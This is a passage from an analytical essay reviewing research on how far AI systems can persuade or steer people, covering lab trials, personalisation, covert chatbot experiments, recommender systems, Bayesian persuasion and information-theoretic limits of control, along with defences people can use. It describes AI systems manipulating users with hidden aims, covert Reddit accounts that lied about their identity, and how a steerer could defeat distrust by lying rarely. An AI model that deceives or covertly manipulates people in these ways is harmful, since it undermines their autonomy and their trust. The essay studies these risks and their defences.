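Part of AI's advantage may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so participants may have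 seen little point in arguing. This would help an AI persuade people even if it had no model of them. It doesn't explain the result with the debaters, because those participants didn't know what they were talking to.

### What a profile adds

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much personal information helps a model persuade. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and they personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In the other two, they used this information, along with details such as age and party affiliation, to train the model or to select its replies.

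On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Even without a profile, a model gets some information about a person from their replies, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to that information. In the same study, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Some of that gain may have come from answering the person's objections, and some from having more room for facts.

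Predicting how people would respond helped more than having a profile of them. A second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicted how much a possible reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. These two steps, action-conditional prediction and search, correspond to the first two premises of the argument that an AI could steer people by modelling them. This method added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively for conversation. Those models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

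Other trials disagree about personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions on controversial American political issues and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was debating. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites this result but notes that other large studies found little benefit from personalisation over strong generic prompts. Outperforming humans doesn't by itself show how much the demographic information contributed, since AI without a profile can also outperform them.

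*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both, so a mistaken model of someone can be worse than no model.

The gains may be small partly because people respond similarly to the same arguments. Matching messages to households helped the electricity company only because each message worked on just half of them. If the same facts persuade nearly everyone, knowing about the individual adds little. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI did significantly better than the humans in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined.

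Another possible reason is that the profiles contained little information. Demographic details barely improved Park and colleagues' predictions of individual survey answers, so tailoring based on those details was unlikely to achieve much. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages would have far more information about them. Few trials have tested even simple profiles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

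Personalisation might also matter before any persuasion begins. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models used earlier conversations or a survey about the person. People who used these personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from people whose model had neither. A model that got people to confide in it would have more chances to influence them, even if its arguments were no better.

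### Opinions and actions

Getting someone to act may require different methods from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

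The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18 in the two experiments, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the AI combine the others as the conversation went on, raised signing by 23.7 points. The explanation based on the amount of information is therefore well supported only for opinions. Nobody tested a slowed AI in the donation experiment.

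The effects on opinions came mostly from people who didn't already support the cause, while the effects on signing came mostly from people who did. So a campaign that wants signatures would benefit from predicting who is sympathetic, which requires only passive prediction, as with Doctorow's refrigerator advertisements.

In the best-known election experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, people talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The experiments measured preferences, not votes. Simon reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. Simon and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) both attribute the effect to relevant facts and evidence. This explanation doesn't require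 the AI to have a detailed model of each voter.

An AI with a hidden aim can also influence people's choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants discussed imaginary financial and emotional problems with an AI and rated possible solutions before and after. In the emotional scenarios, decisions shifted in a harmful direction in 42.3 per cent of cases with a manipulative AI, compared with 12.8 per cent with a neutral one. A version with extra manipulation strategies had about the same effect, at 41.5 per cent. The participants' choices had no real consequences. The experiment compared aims and tactics, so it doesn't show whether knowing more about a participant would have made the AI more influential.

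### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these trials agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between 48 and 75 dollars per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with 100 dollars for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than one might expect given that the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

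In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the trials "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects in the real world. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which would be 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted.

Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least 187 million dollars on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, a difficulty that cloud-seeding researchers also had.

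A third piece of evidence is the failure of covert campaigns by foreign governments. OpenAI's first report on them described five such campaigns, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they had spread. Some got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include deception, building relationships and influencing crowds, and rates current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the trials, and doubts that giving away part of a pound is strong evidence about larger donations.

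Replies to the sceptics explain why evidence of real-world persuasion might be missing, but they don't provide any. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, so the campaigns that people know about may be the clumsy ones. Campaigns have had little time to learn to use the newest models, and research lags behind the models too. According to Linch, studies published before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025. Election results and polls are also too crude to detect a small effect.

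In one covert experiment, researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Linch reports that the accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Ethical rules keep most trials from testing such methods, although a real manipulator might well use them. However, the people on this forum had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to get their attention first.

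Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested that problem directly in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation about basic income with an openly persuasive AI.

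Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of 1,500 dollars a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

A lack of information about the participants probably doesn't explain the difference. The chatbot had information on which side to argue against, and the researchers had asked participants who already used another AI to bring a document from it describing their preferences. But the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

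Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more, so too little exposure wasn't the only problem. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to do unnoticed. Even these brief arguments made participants rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and less worth recommending.

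A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept mild, and did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to shift easily, and they required participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Ordinary users rarely raise politics. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting.

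### Learning from many users at once

A chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade someone, but a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos an app shows, already has people's attention. Tadepalli's argument explicitly excludes recommender systems. They can also influence people by trial and error. Suppose an app shows a new ranking of posts to a million users and the old one to another million, and 5.2 per cent of the first group click on a certain kind of link, compared with 5.0 per cent of the second. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.03 percentage points, so the new ranking almost certainly caused the increase. The company can keep it and test another change the next week.

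As with the heater under integral control, nobody has to predict the effect of a change or understand why it works. With enough users, the company can find effects too small to notice in any one person. Real recommender systems usually combine such tests with predictions of what each user will click, so they do model individuals, though often only in this respect.

Field experiments show that changing a feed can change behaviour. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking, around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly over three months. The usual ranking therefore kept people on the platforms longer, an outcome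 that a company can measure and improve every day. The experiment didn't test a ranking designed to change opinions.

In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking closer to that. For ten days, they varied how many posts hostile to political opponents appeared in volunteers' X feeds. Showing more or fewer of these posts moved people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the posts by their content, without modelling how each volunteer would react.

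## What limits steering when the model of a person is right?

Today's AI systems have imperfect models of the people they talk to, so better models might make the systems more persuasive. But even if an AI could correctly predict how a person would respond to anything it said or showed them, how far it could steer that person would still depend on how they reason, what else they hear and whether they resist.

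### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

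Without any investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones then test positive. A positive result makes guilt 50 per cent likely, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge does this despite knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

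No other test gets more convictions. A test sorts defendants into groups, and the judge's belief about each group is the share of guilty people in it. The groups together contain 30 guilty people in every 100, so the judge's beliefs, weighted by the size of each group, must average 0.3. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, the average belief about them is at least 0.5, and the belief about the rest can't be below zero. So

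0.3 ≥ 0.5 × c + 0 × (1 − c),

which means that c is at most 0.6. In general, the ceiling is the judge's starting belief (the *prior*) divided by the belief needed to convict. If only 5 per cent of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get at most 10 per cent convicted. Spreading the evidence over several hearings wouldn't help, because the average would stay the same at every step.

To design the best test, the prosecutor needs to know only the judge's prior and threshold. Knowing more about the judge wouldn't raise the maximum conviction rate, but a small error about the threshold could eliminate convictions altogether. An incriminating result from the best test raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, so a judge who needed 0.51 would acquit everyone. A prosecutor who wasn't sure of the threshold could design the test for 0.55 and get about 55 per cent of defendants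 convicted by either judge.

The prosecutor gains from the test because the verdict changes suddenly at 0.5. Honest evidence has no average effect on an action that is proportional to belief. Suppose a donor gives a charity 10 pounds multiplied by the probability that its programme works. If that probability starts at 0.3, the donor will give 3 pounds on average, whatever studies the charity pays for.

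This seems to conflict with the trials in which AI moved people's opinions by about 14 points on average. A Bayesian who knew what kind of arguments to expect would not, on average, move in a predictable direction. The participants may have underestimated how good the arguments would be, or not allowed enough for hearing only one side. An opinion about a policy is also more than a belief about a fact. The ceiling therefore may not hold for real audiences. It also applies only to influence through information, because Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments and anything else that changes what the judge gains from each verdict.

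### Listeners who don't follow Bayes' rule

Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, gives the same prosecutor a judge who updates by a different rule:

odds of guilt = (prior odds)^α × (how many times likelier the result is if guilty)^β.

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. If α is below 1, the judge gives too little weight to how common guilt is, an error that psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

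Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 1. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or about 0.43, but the judge treats them as √0.43, or about 0.65. The prosecutor can then use a test that comes out positive for 65 per cent of innocent defendants, which raises convictions from 60 to 76 per cent.

The prosecutor can win even more convictions by first holding a hearing with no evidence. The judge leaves the hearing believing that the odds of guilt are 0.65, and when the test result arrives, treats those odds as √0.65, or about 0.81. The conviction rate rises to 87 per cent. Kobayashi proves that a prosecutor can always gain by communicating in two steps when α is between 0 and 1.

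Other errors make people harder to persuade. Suppose a stubborn judge moves only a fifth of the way from the prior to the belief that Bayes' rule requires. Conclusive proof then raises the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to just 0.44, so no single piece of evidence can secure a conviction. But a second conclusive proof raises that belief to 0.55. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that persuaders gain from sending a series of messages to people who update this cautiously. Kobayashi proves that, for a large class of updating rules, timing never matters if and only if people reach the same belief whether several messages arrive together or one after another.

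An accurate model is more valuable when people make such errors. If the prosecutor used the 65 per cent test on a judge who follows Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the judge's belief only to 0.40, and the judge would convict nobody. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) argues more generally that the best way to present evidence depends on how the listener actually updates.

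### Lies and rivals

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a judge follows Bayes' rule and understands the situation, no way of communicating, including lying, wins a prosecutor more convictions than honestly reporting the result of a well-chosen test. If the prosecutor were free to call everyone guilty, the judge would ignore the claim.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a case in between, where an official report is sometimes honest and sometimes whatever the sender wants, and the listener can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor can fake a fifth of all test results. The judge knows this and trusts positive results less, but the prosecutor can compensate by making the real test more accurate, so that only two-sevenths of innocent defendants test positive instead of three-sevenths. Convictions stay at 60 per cent. If the prosecutor fakes more than three-sevenths of the results,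 even a perfect real test can't raise the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, and convictions fall to zero.

A rival changes the result much more. Suppose a defence lawyer can order another test after seeing the prosecutor's result. A positive result from the prosecutor's best test leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5, so the lawyer needs very little evidence. The lawyer could order a test that finds proof of guilt in 1 per cent of guilty defendants and otherwise finds nothing. In 99.5 per cent of the cases where the first test was positive, the second will find nothing, the judge's belief will drop just below 0.5, and the judge will acquit.

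The prosecutor's best response is a test that always reveals the truth, because the lawyer can't cast doubt on a certainty. The judge then convicts 30 per cent of defendants, all of them guilty. The lawyer only needs to appear in a random half of cases, because the misleading test then leads to convictions only in the other half. That brings its total down to about 30 per cent, no better than the accurate test.

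Understanding the judge better wouldn't help the prosecutor here. A more capable prosecutor would have to keep the lawyer out of court or find evidence the lawyer can't check. Similarly, rival AI systems would protect people only if they argued for different sides and people listened to both.

Competition can also make persuasion more expensive. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) consider tests whose cost is proportional to the uncertainty, measured by entropy, that they are expected to remove. The prosecutor's misleading test removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty about guilt, while one that reveals the truth removes 0.88. At a constant price per bit, the prosecutor therefore pays about three times as much for half as many convictions when the lawyer is present.

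### Having enough different responses

A steerer also needs enough different actions to deal with different people. Before his work with Conant on the good regulator theorem, Ashby stated this as the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His example is a game in which one player picks a row of a table and the other, having seen the row, picks a column. Here is a version with the electricity company, showing when each kind of household would do its washing after each message:

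| Household | Message about money | Message about pollution | Apology for past bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short of money** | Night | Morning | Evening |
| **Worried about pollution** | Evening | Night | Morning |
| **Angry with the company** | Morning | Evening | Night |

If the company knows a household's kind, it can get any of the three results from that household. Without the apology, it can't get angry households to wash at night. If it has only one message, it can't influence how the three kinds differ.

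Ashby's law applies to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Taking logarithms gives

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

where V, the *variety*, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the controller. For example, a timer that allows washing machines to run only at night would work on all three kinds of household.

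The condition about columns is essential. A fire alarm empties a building whatever each person inside is thinking, so one action deals with every case. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may make designers overlook effective controllers. This seems right, and it matters for persuasion because the same facts seem to persuade most people.

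### What the steerer can observe

Even a complete model of what each action does may be useless to someone who doesn't know the system's present state. For example, a button in a corridor might toggle a lamp behind a closed door. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, someone who knows exactly what the button does still can't use it to make sure the lamp is off unless they first look through the keyhole.

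Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), turned this into a general bound. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy of a system's state. Then

ΔH with feedback ≤ ΔH without feedback + I,

where the term without feedback is the largest reduction possible without observing the state, and I is the information the controller gathers about the state, in bits. The lamp's entropy starts at 1 bit. Pressing the button blindly doesn't reduce it, so the first term on the right is zero. A clear look provides 1 bit of information and allows a reduction of 1 bit. If the view is so poor that the observer is right only 89 per cent of the time, it provides half a bit. The observer can then get the lamp off 89 per cent of the time, which leaves half a bit of entropy.

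A separate "off" button would remove the need to look, since pressing it leaves the lamp off either way. Messages to people also differ in how much the sender needs to know. A message about pollution might please some households and irritate others, so the company needs to know which are which, but a large enough discount might appeal to almost everyone.

Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, though they note that control takes more than that. Later work extended their analysis to more general measures of cost, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

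Keeping a system in a chosen state takes a continuing supply of information if the system keeps changing at random. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove that the controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would grow if control stopped. For something that flips between two states at a rate γ, keeping it in the chosen state a share ρ of the time requires at least

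(2ρ − 1) γ ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

units of information, where one unit is about 1.44 bits. If it flips once a day on average, a share of 70 per cent requires about 0.5 bits a day, 90 per cent about 2.5 bits, and 99 per cent about 6.5 bits. The requirement grows without limit as ρ approaches 100 per cent, so steering such a system is cheap compared with controlling it reliably.

Applying these results to people is only an analogy until someone defines the states, actions and outcomes. A researcher could sort a person's moods into three kinds or three thousand, and Ashby's law would imply a different limit on control in each case. Nobody knows how many bits of entropy a person's political opinions have, or whether they change at random.

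For a rough calculation, we can treat each choice in the game with two squares as a system with two states, which has an entropy of 1 bit if the player is indifferent. The best fixed schedules got players to choose the target 64 per cent of the time, leaving 0.94 bits of entropy, and the adaptive programs reached 70 per cent, leaving 0.88. If no fixed schedule could do better than 64 per cent, the adaptive programs needed at least 0.06 bits of information about the player per choice. Watching a single earlier choice can provide up to 1 bit, so this bound hardly restricts the programs. An AI that talks to someone for an hour would probably gather far more information than the bound requires.

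### Tossing a coin

A person can also make themselves harder to predict. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If the second player decides by tossing a fair coin, the first will win half the time on average, even with a perfect model of the second player. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the first player can win 60 per cent of the time by always choosing heads.

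Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, uses the term *control loss* for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the controller knows both the system's state and its own action. For a person who tosses a fair coin after hearing everything the AI has to say, this uncertainty is one bit. The coin gives the AI nothing to exploit, whereas anyone could control the tea drinker who always defied the forecast. A more capable AI could do better only by learning how the coin will land, for example because the "coin" is an app that it controls, or by influencing whether the person uses the coin at all.

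In the game with two squares, someone who chose by coin toss would have escaped the steering and could have expected to earn as much as the average player facing RaCaS. Randomising usually has a bigger downside, because the choice no longer depends on which option is better. Someone who tosses a coin between a savings account paying 4 per cent and one paying 1 per cent will earn 2.5 per cent on average.

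A person who decides by tossing a coin can still be steered by whoever chooses the options. A company that makes both brands of coffee on the shelf gets the sale whichever one the coin picks. A steerer can also make one option so much better that the person no longer wants to toss a coin, but this requires providing a real benefit.

### Demanding better evidence

Another defence is to trust a persuader less than a neutral source. With the prosecutor's best test, the judge gets 70 of every 100 verdicts right, convicting all 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones. Acquitting everybody would also give 70 correct verdicts, so the judge loses nothing by ignoring the test.

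Suppose the judge announces that this prosecutor must show that guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best test now leads to about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, 30 of them correct, and the judge gets about 97 verdicts right. An accurate model of the judge doesn't help the prosecutor, because it only predicts that weaker evidence will fail. The rule is hard for the judge to keep, because it requires acquittal even when the evidence makes guilt 80 per cent likely and convicting seems the better choice.

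People may also have to learn from experience which sources to distrust. Suppose the judge expects honest reports of the original test, which should be positive 60 per cent of the time, but the prosecutor has started faking results. If every report is positive, a judge who starts out thinking honesty and faking equally likely will, after ten reports, think faking over 100 times as likely as honesty. If the prosecutor fakes just enough to make 70 per cent positive, reaching 100 to 1 typically takes about 210 reports, even if the judge suspects exactly this.

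The cautious liar gains about 21 extra convictions in that time, while the reckless one gains about four. A more capable steerer could therefore defeat this kind of learning by lying rarely, though its progress would be slower. Checking individual claims is a better defence, because a single false result can then expose the prosecutor.

### Cutting off the channel

Ashby contrasts two ways of surviving attacks. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and parry each thrust, while a tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of attack without the tortoise knowing anything about them. A person who argues with a persuasive AI is like the fencer and may lose to a better opponent, but a person who doesn't use the AI is protected like the tortoise.

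A message that never reaches someone, directly or through other people, can't influence them, however skillfully it was written. A more capable AI would have to find another route, such as the person's friends, or make itself so useful that few people want to give it up. Blocking messages also keeps out good information. A judge who refused to hear any evidence would get 70 verdicts in 100 right, while one who saw the results of an honest and perfectly accurate test would get all 100 right.

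A less drastic option is to keep using the AI but tell it less. This reduces the advantage the AI gets from feedback, but not what it can do without knowing the person. In the game with two squares, fixed schedules achieved most of the shift that adaptive programs did. In the large British study of political persuasion, personalisation added so little that hiding personal details from the AI would have made hardly any difference.
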